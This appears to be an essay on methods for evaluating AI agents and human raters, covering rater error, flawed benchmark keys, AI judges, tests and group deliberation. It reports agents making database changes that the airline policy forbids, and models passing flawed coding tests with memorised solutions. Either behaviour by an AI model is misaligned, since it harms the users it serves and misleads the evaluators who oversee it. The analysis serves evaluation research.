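For agents, the time needed for extra ratings depends on how long each judgement takes. Judgements in the Remote Labor Index take 11.4 minutes on average, so three ratings for each of its 240 projects take about 137 hours per agent, and ten would take 456. An organiser could save time by asking ten people about a sample of projects where taste matters, such as advertisements, and keeping three raters for the rest.

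### Separating mistakes from real differences

Raters also skim, misread instructions and click the wrong button. If one rater in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, the answers will split about 95% to 5% even when all the raters hold the same view. Someone who treats all disagreement as information might mistake those errors for a minority opinion.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference, choosing one or more labels per pair and explaining each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

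One pair began with a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Raters had to decide whether it followed that they "can cost as much as $5". One rater said yes but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. Two answered that the text gave no maximum price, which everyone accepted. The fourth said that the text contradicted the $5 figure, but later changed their mind. The study's rule counted the fourth rater's original answer as an error, although two of the other raters thought the explanation for it made sense.

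This procedure removed 129 (15%) of the 878 different labels that the 500 pairs had received. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used in DelegationBench, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the team instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted, though removing unpopular answers tends to raise agreement whether or not those answers are wrong. After raters had withdrawn their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained.

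The procedure takes about 41 hours per rater and is hard to replace with a shortcut. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways of ranking the labels by how likely they were to be errors. A random 100 labels would include about 15 errors. The 100 labels with the least support among ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers included 35, so most of the unpopular labels were not errors by the study's definition. Ranking the labels by how many of the other raters accepted their explanations found 47, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, found 46 when it read the explanations. Current models may do better, but these results suggest that a rater's reasons are more useful for finding mistakes than the number of people who agree.

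Errors may account for only a small part of the disagreement in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between AI replies. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Another approach is to look for patterns across many ratings. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide errors into those caused by a difficult item, a rater's lasting tendencies and a momentary slip. A rater who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next has probably slipped. A rater without medical knowledge may give the same wrong answer about vitamin D both times. The clearest way to detect slips is therefore to have people judge some items twice, but few organisers do this. *Interpretive Variation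 and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) avoids the need for repeat judgments by treating votes that are unusual for the rater who cast them as the most likely to be inconsistent.

These patterns can't show whether a lasting difference is legitimate. Someone who consistently misunderstands vitamin D and someone who consistently finds a certain joke offensive look alike in the statistics. Chew and colleagues therefore include a second version of their model, in which each rater can have their own correct answer. They also provide a test of which version fits a task better. But people can share a stable misconception, so the organiser still has to decide whether the question has one right answer.

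### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreement

Discussion can provide further evidence, as long as the raters don't have to agree. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers to judge either whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic or, using an official definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. After labelling texts alone, the workers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and discussed the text in two rounds of anonymous chat. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The team counted a disagreement as resolved only if all three chose the same label.

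The workers also said why they thought they had disagreed. If everyone in a group considered the case a matter of personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. The corresponding figure was about a quarter for both vague definitions and contradictory evidence. This fits the idea that some disagreements come from the question or the item and can't be resolved by more discussion. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, when they already knew the outcome. A group might have called the case subjective only because it had failed to agree, so the finding doesn't show that an organiser could tell in advance which disputes discussion would resolve.

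The type of task was a poor guide to whether a disagreement would be resolved. Disagreements about sarcasm were at least as likely to be resolved as those about people and places, even though the second task was clearly defined. An organiser therefore can't assume that every dispute on a subjective task is worth keeping, or that every dispute on a factual task will be resolved.

Discussion also corrected errors. The team had an answer key for 25 of the sentences about people and places, and workers' labels on these were significantly more accurate after discussion. Workers who reconsidered their answers without discussion, whether or not they saw how others had voted, showed no detectable improvement, although these two groups had only 24 and 26 members. The accuracy scores left out "irresolvable" answers, which may have exaggerated the benefit of discussion if workers used that option on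 the hardest sentences.

A failure to agree doesn't prove that both sides have a point. Some workers complained that their partners gave one-word replies, and a stubborn rater can prolong any dispute. Agreement can also be wrong, and it was wrong more often when workers thought the case needed expertise they lacked. The "irresolvable" option is still useful because it removes the pressure to invent a consensus, and the organiser can use the reasons raters give to decide what to do next.

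*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes one such next step for raters who disagree about the criteria. They discuss the case and write a guideline for similar future cases, but don't have to agree on a verdict for the current one. If raters still disagree when they share a definition and have seen the same evidence, the organiser has a much better reason to publish their differing verdicts.

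## The case for checks outside human opinion

Voting, discussion and published splits all rely on human opinion, but some questions can be checked without it. A program can run an agent's code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument step by step. A database record shows whether an agent cancelled a booking, and later results show whether a plan worked. Supporters of such checks argue that they should override human verdicts wherever they exist. If three raters agree that a program works, that is evidence that it does, but the evidence no longer counts if the program crashes when someone runs it.

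### How a faulty standard distorts scores

A mistake in the reference standard affects the score of every system that organisers measure against it. Suppose each item has two possible answers. The standard is right with probability r, the system is right with probability s, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability rs. Both are wrong with probability (1 − r)(1 − s), and they then agree as well, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

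agreement rate = rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

The table shows the scores when the standard is right 90% of the time.

| System's true accuracy | Score against the standard |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |

A perfect system loses ten points for being right where the standard is wrong. The gaps between systems also shrink, since each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points to the score, or 0.8 here. An organiser who knows r can undo the distortion by solving the formula for s:

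s = (agreement rate + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

With a score of 82%, this gives 0.72 / 0.8, or 90%. But an organiser rarely knows r without an outside check, and nobody knows it for the DevAI experts' consensus.

The correction also fails if the system and the standard make the same mistakes. Suppose a system has picked up the raters' habits. It is right on 95% of the items that the standard gets right, but on only 20% of those that the standard gets wrong. Over 1,000 items, the counts would be:

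| | Standard right | Standard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 20 |
| System wrong | 45 | 80 |

The system is right on only 87.5% of items, but it agrees with the standard on 935 of them, so it scores 93.5% and beats the perfect system's 90%. If errors were independent, no system could score higher than the standard's accuracy. A higher score is therefore a sign of shared mistakes, but only someone who knows the standard's accuracy would notice that the score is too high.

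When the answer is a number or a formula, two wrong answers rarely match, so the second term in the formula for the agreement rate is close to zero and the rate is close to rs.

### Wrong answers in expert keys

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. Experts contributed the problems with their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. The same formula can be written in many ways, so the team had the agents calculate numerical answers, which a program could compare with the answer key. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems.

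Astra's first score was lower, in the "late eighties" according to Suvrat Raju, one of the study's coordinators, who is quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models' responses repeatedly marked the experts' answers as wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several cases. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra's answer was correct in all of these cases.

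Astra's first score, in the high eighties, means it matched the key on about 44 of the 50 problems, so the experts probably corrected about five answers in the key. The original key would then have been right 90% of the time and Astra 98% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 88%, which is consistent with the first score. Of Astra's six apparent errors, five would have been errors in the key.

Astra's objections showed the experts where to look, but the experts changed their answers because they found errors in their own calculations. Tabarrok's conclusion that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts therefore goes too far. The objections alone would have been weaker evidence, because Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve when it had no web access.

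*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found many more faults in older benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. Physicists examined the 98 questions on which the benchmark's grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or the reference answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model was wrong in only 8. Across six physics benchmarks, 19 of 308 apparent errors were real errors by the model.

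Some reference answers were incorrect, and other questions left out information needed to solve them. One problem asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. A grading program also gave no credit for an answer of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in a different form, √6P/18.

After the team removed the 86 faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% on all 202 questions to 78.7% on the remaining 116. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the team had looked for faults only among questions on which the model was repeatedly marked wrong. If the model and the key shared a mistake, the question stayed in and the model's answer still counted as correct. In the earlier 1,000-item example, an auditor who checked every disagreement and corrected the key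 would raise the system's score from 93.5% to 95.5%, further above its true accuracy of 87.5%. Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree.

The faults are still a serious problem. They affect 86 of 202 questions, or 43%, and an audit of the other questions could only add to that total. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

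These audits still relied on human judgement, because experts were overruling other experts, but a physicist who doubts a calculation can repeat it. Errors in a standard can make scores misleading and also harm the models trained on it. Training on human approval rewards whatever raters accept, so it can make wrong answers more convincing. Ansari and colleagues similarly warn that optimising for a flawed benchmark can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

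### Forbidden changes to a database

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, a record of its actions can be more informative than the conversation. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Someone who reads only the conversation may think it went well.

This happened in an experiment that Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. Im recorded 2,160 conversations, or episodes, and scored each in four ways:

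1. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer.
2. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the log of the agent's tool calls.
3. The same judge read these along with the policy.
4. A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent had made one.

When the AI judge without the policy evaluated an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

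To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a product manager from the same organisation independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the stored answers or any evaluator's verdict. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of episodes (kappa 0.69), and on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone in 75.0% (kappa 0.48). They agreed on whether it had followed the policy in only 65.0%. After meeting to clarify that criterion, they judged it again separately and agreed in 74.2% of episodes, with a kappa of only 0.31. They then settled the 80 disputed labels across the three questions in a second meeting.

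The human standard was therefore a consensus between two colleagues, one of whom had designed the study. As a check, Im repeated the main comparisons using only the labels the two had agreed on independently. On the first two questions, the AI judge still did worse than both the simple rule and the benchmark's scoring.

The table compares the evaluators with the human labels. Im had shortened some conversations in the main experiment, so the AI judges in this table read the full versions. The last column covers the episodes where the human answer to all three questions was yes.

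| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, with or without the policy | 0 or 1 | 6 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The simple rule's perfect score in the first column follows from how Im defined forbidden changes. A change counted as forbidden if the human label said the decision was wrong and the task didn't call for the change. The rule flags every change of that kind, so it couldn't have missed any of the 11. More important, GPT-4.1-mini missed nearly all of them, even when it was given the policy.

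The second column is a fairer test of the rule because it includes every wrong decision about whether to change the database. The rule missed 29 of the 53. In 25 of those, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but its content or timing was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, caught more of the 53 than the rule did, but it missed six forbidden changes and rejected more correct episodes. When given the policy, it caught almost everything but also rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Newer models may be better at distinguishing correct episodes from incorrect ones.

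The benchmark's scoring came closest to the human labels overall, but it needs a complete stored answer for every task, which a real airline wouldn't have. The rule needs only one piece of information for each kind of request, although someone still has to decide when a change is appropriate.

When judging whether the agent had followed the policy, every evaluator in the main experiment matched the human labels less often than answering "yes" every time would have. The two human labelers also agreed least on this question, so unreliable labels may be part of the reason. A database can show that the agent cancelled a reservation, but not how to interpret an unclear policy.

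### Judging decisions by their results

Sometimes the only outside check is to wait and see what happens. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether models could choose well in the middle of a long task. Some questions came from pairs of attempts at the same programming or machine-learning task that started alike and then took different directions, only one of them successfully. Others came from a single attempt in which an agent hit a dead end and changed course. A model saw the work up to the decision and chose between the two directions, and the recorded results determined the right answer.

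The best of the 14 models scored 59.7%. A model got credit for a question only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Pan and colleagues also had two people review 100 of the questions. After seeing summaries of what had happened, the reviewers expressed a clear preference 172 times, and 170 matched the label. This shows that people could recognise the better direction in hindsight, but it doesn't independently confirm the labels, because the reviewers' judgments and the labels were based on the same results. The team had also discarded any question on which its AI judges disagreed with the label after reading the full record, so the remaining questions were unusually clear.

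A good decision can also turn out badly. Suppose one direction succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. An organiser tries each once and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one succeeded. The better direction wins in 35% of all pairs (0.7 × 0.5) and the worse one in 15% (0.3 × 0.5), so 30% of the pairs the organiser keeps would have the wrong label. Pan and colleagues tried to keep only cases in which the result clearly followed from the decision, which should reduce this problem. Repeating each direction several times would reduce it further but cost more.

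### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics offers the strictest check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. This is useful because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, no mathematician can personally check every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can rely on a result wherever it appeared.

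In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof assistant Lean, about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Three related papers are too few to compare error rates, but a complete Lean proof could not have contained that mistake, which a human reader could easily have missed.

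Lean can check a proof, but it can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the formal statement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so Lean would rightly accept the proof even though the program doesn't sort lists. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

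Readers can also misunderstand what a proof covers. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 of OpenAI's results that have Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a more limited result from the same paper. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code might still assume that Lean had checked the main result.

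Xena therefore recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal proofs, but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

A proof checker still makes the human task much smaller. Someone has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, but doesn't have to verify every step of a long argument. If mathematicians disagree about the match, they can vote or discuss it, as raters do.

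### Human choices inside automated tests

Software tests are more common than formal proofs but much less thorough. A test runs a program on examples, and whoever writes the test chooses those examples and decides what counts as a correct result. Critics of automated checks argue that testing only moves human opinion to an earlier stage.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects, shows how much can go wrong. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three software experts independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

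OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

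Most of the flawed tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed from the original programmer's. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. Others checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

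Some models passed such tests because they had seen the original solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that its training data had included the project's release notes, which described the option. Matching the faults in the tests earned a better score than solving the problem as described, just as a system can score better by copying its raters' mistakes.

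OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were so incomplete that they accepted unfinished work. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the 731 public tasks, which leaves about 144 failures. The audit's lower count was 200 broken tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. Those passes are hard to interpret because the model may have done the work properly, guessed an unstated requirement or benefited from a weak test.

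Safeguards that check an agent's actions before they take effect can also be faulty. In one of Im's retail episodes, an AI verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The software passed the verifier only the first 800 characters of each database result, and the order's status came at character 950.

Even a well-designed test may not measure everything an organiser cares about. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. The newest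 model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be quite different for current agents.

The maintainers were an imperfect standard too. When METR gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote them, they accepted only 68%. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. This assumes that maintainers never accept a solution they should reject. If they accepted 10% of the unacceptable ones, the adjusted score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

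If a maintainer believes a program works but a sound test shows that it's broken, the test result should take precedence. Such a test doesn't measure whether working code is too messy to maintain, so an organiser can use tests to check whether code works and a panel to judge maintainability. When a test result conflicts with a rater's judgment on the same question, someone should examine the case before deciding which is right, since either may be wrong.

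## Whether discussion corrects errors or spreads them

A test or a proof checker can settle few disputes between raters, so an organiser usually has to choose between counting votes and letting the raters talk. Supporters of voting and supporters of consensus disagree about whether people who talk tend to correct one another's mistakes or spread them. Discussion improves on a vote only if lone dissenters persuade the group far more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Groups solving logic puzzles probably meet that condition, but other groups may not, and psychologists have studied several reasons why they might not.

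### Following the first speakers

Someone has to speak first in an open discussion, and the others may anchor on that opinion, staying too close to it when they form their own. *A normative theory of luck* gives two reasons why people follow a popular choice. They may believe that others know something they don't, or they may feel uncomfortable opposing the crowd. The first reason can mislead a panel even if nobody on it is afraid to disagree.

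Suppose seven raters, each right 80% of the time, announce their verdicts in turn. Each one adds their own opinion as one vote to the verdicts so far and announces whichever side is ahead, or their own opinion if the sides are tied. When the first two raters agree, everyone after them announces the same verdict, whatever they privately think. The first two are both wrong 4% of the time, so the group is unanimously wrong on one item in 25. If the raters had written down their verdicts before anyone spoke, they would all have been wrong on only about one item in 78,000. Overall, the majority is right 93.7% of the time when the raters speak in turn and 96.7% when they vote separately.

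Real raters may be harder to sway than the hypothetical ones in this calculation, so it shows only how an early mistake could spread. That risk is a good reason to have raters record their verdicts before they meet, as the DevAI experts did.

### Facts that only one member knows

A discussion can correct a mistake only if someone mentions the relevant fact. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups bring up such facts. Students read about three fictional candidates for student body president and then chose one in groups of four. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good points and eight neutral ones.

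In 18 groups, every member read all the facts. In another 21, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones, and all of B's good points but only one bad one. The researchers divided the missing facts among each group's four members, so the four could have learned all the facts by sharing what they had read. They also warned all the participants that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

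Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the groups with divided information, only 24% chose A and 71% chose B. Discussion made matters worse, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how facts come up in conversation. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read before they met.

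The researchers expected disagreement to help by forcing a fuller discussion. In a third set of groups, they divided the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. Only 2 of the 17 groups that reached a decision chose A, so the disagreement did not help.

In the experiment, 25 groups began with three members preferring one candidate and the fourth preferring another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose A even though information was divided among their members began with at least two members who favoured A. A rater who is the only one to notice a fault might likewise fail to persuade the others.

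However, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts to mislead the groups. They also limit their theory to matters of judgement, where no accepted method can prove an answer right. A rater can show others that they are mistaken by opening a log and pointing to a crash, but a student who preferred A had no such proof to offer.

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, a question with a correct answer. All three members received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The groups again spent more time on what they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the divided information they discussed. The lesson for a grading panel is to bring out early the facts that only some raters know. For example, the organiser could have each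 rater list the files they opened and the faults they found, and circulate the lists before anyone argues for a verdict.

### Agreement without improvement

People can also influence one another without exchanging arguments. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people for numerical estimates and studied what happened when they learned one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues report that the estimates became more alike without the group becoming more accurate, and that the true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. They also report that people became more confident without good reason.

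In this invented example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 150, see one another's answers and then estimate it again.

| | Estimates | Average | Error of the average | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 80, 100, 120, 190 | 110 | 40 | 56 |
| After | 95, 105, 110, 115, 125 | 110 | 40 | 40 |

The group's average is no better than before. But the first set of estimates showed that the group was unsure, while the second suggests that the answer lies between 95 and 125. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) similarly warn in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that members of a crowd with a shared bias may appear to agree on an answer that is far from the truth.

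Other researchers have found that influence makes individual estimates more accurate. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised by the 2011 result because an earlier study had found that people's estimates improved when they received statistics or arguments from the rest of the group. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an experiment with groups of six in which the median individual error on one task, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 as participants saw one another's answers. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar improvements whether people saw all the answers or only an average.

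The invented example shows how these findings can all be true. The average individual error fell from 56 to 40, so each person would be right to say that seeing the others' answers had helped. But the error of the group's average didn't change, and that is the only error that matters for a panel that publishes a single verdict.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that social influence cannot be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group's first opinions are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a related conclusion from data on 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends on the spread of the first estimates combined with how centralised the group is, meaning how much a few members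 influence everyone else.

When verdicts are yes-or-no, convergence means unanimity. If dissenters always gave in, every verdict would end up unanimous but no more accurate than a majority vote. An organiser who keeps the first-round votes can still tell which verdicts were doubtful.

### People judging claims argued by AI

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the evaluation of AI. Some researchers hope that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question. Carro and colleagues tested whether such debates help people find the right answer, and whether talking to other people afterwards helps further.

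Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, one choice was whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or funded exploratory research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Participants rated their confidence in their choice and then, in most of the experiments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

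Among 92 people who then simply answered the same question again, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Other participants read a debate, answered again and then talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four. A researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part. Each person then gave a final answer privately, and the group did not have to agree. In a separate experiment, each participant talked with two AI models that took opposite sides.

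| What the percentages count | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts of 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| The same panels, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| 127 people in chat rooms | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 people who talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

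The participants never voted. Carro and colleagues created the 72 panels afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes and counting their answers. Both voting rows therefore measure the effect of reading a debate, so the figures don't show that voting raised accuracy by 19 points while discussion lowered it by one. The voting rows also count panels, while the other two rows count individual people, so the 62.5% and the 62.2% are not comparable.

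A majority vote also magnifies a change in individual accuracy. After reading the debate, 43 of the 216 people in the 72 panels switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 switched the other way, a net gain of 13 percentage points. If the accuracy of independent judges rises by that amount, from 45.4% to 58.4%, Condorcet's formula predicts that the accuracy of three-person majorities will rise from 43.1% to 62.5%, exactly as it did in the panels. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that all the judges are alike, but it suggests that people corrected their answers because of the debate and that counting votes by majority made the gain look larger.

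The panels differed greatly. In half of them, most members had started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Voting could not remove a misconception that most of a panel shared. Even after the debate, the majority in these panels was right only 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% in the other half.

The fairest measure of discussion's effect in this study is the change in the same people's answers before and after they talked. In the chat rooms, 80 of the 127 people were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards. Six had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. With so few switches, a gain or loss of about five percentage points is still possible. Average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. The people who talked with AI models did slightly better, gaining three right answers, but that could easily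 be chance.

The rise in confidence could mislead an organiser. Before any discussion, people who rated their confidence at 85 or above were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for everyone, so confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. If discussion makes people more confident whether or not they are right, a high rating afterwards is weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

These discussions might have achieved so little because the participants had no separate evidence to share. Everyone in a chat room had read the same debate, in which two capable debaters had already made the case for each side, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion doesn't automatically help, but much weaker evidence about a grading panel whose members have inspected different parts of an agent's work.

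### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested discussion among AI judges, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which newer ones have since overtaken. Because these models already knew most of the answers, the researchers created disagreement by giving each judge a true or false belief about the general subject and telling it to respond from that perspective. Each panel had three or seven judges, with one more on the larger side than on the other. Half the panels had a majority with the false belief, so accuracy started close to 50% when all the judges were copies of one model.

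The table shows the results for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The row for optional agreement counts individual judges, and the other rows count panels.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | no discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion, agreement optional | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
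| Discussion, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Compulsory agreement did the most harm to panels that were already right. Among the 188 panels where most judges had the true belief, 20 lost a correct verdict during the discussion and none gained one. Judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time when agreement was optional and 53.8% of the time when it was compulsory.

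Some of the harm comes from the scoring, though. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels (4.1%). The number of correct panels fell by only 19, from 189 to 170. If all the deadlocked panels had started with a correct majority and that majority had decided, final accuracy would have been 48.2%, just below the 49.0% before discussion. An organiser who sends deadlocked cases to another expert might therefore avoid much of the loss.

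In panels made up of copies of the same model, outnumbered judges abandoned correct answers more often than they adopted them. In groups of three where agreement was optional, outnumbered judges assigned the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those assigned the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In groups of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, but these differences could be due to chance. The judges also had to speak from their assigned belief but could revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so a judge that held out may have been following its instructions.

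Panels that mixed five different models did better. With seven members, the share of judges who were right rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while it fell from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Outnumbered judges in the mixed panels gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and adopted them 27.8% of the time. Mixed panels of three also seemed to improve, but less clearly. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different demographic profiles, so the benefit may not come entirely from the mix of models. They didn't test voting in these panels, so a simple vote might have done just as well.

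AI judges can also favour the argument they read first. When it was not assigned a belief, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first in the debate, and 42.4% if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this effect in this test. Organisers who use small models as judges should therefore present the arguments in both orders.

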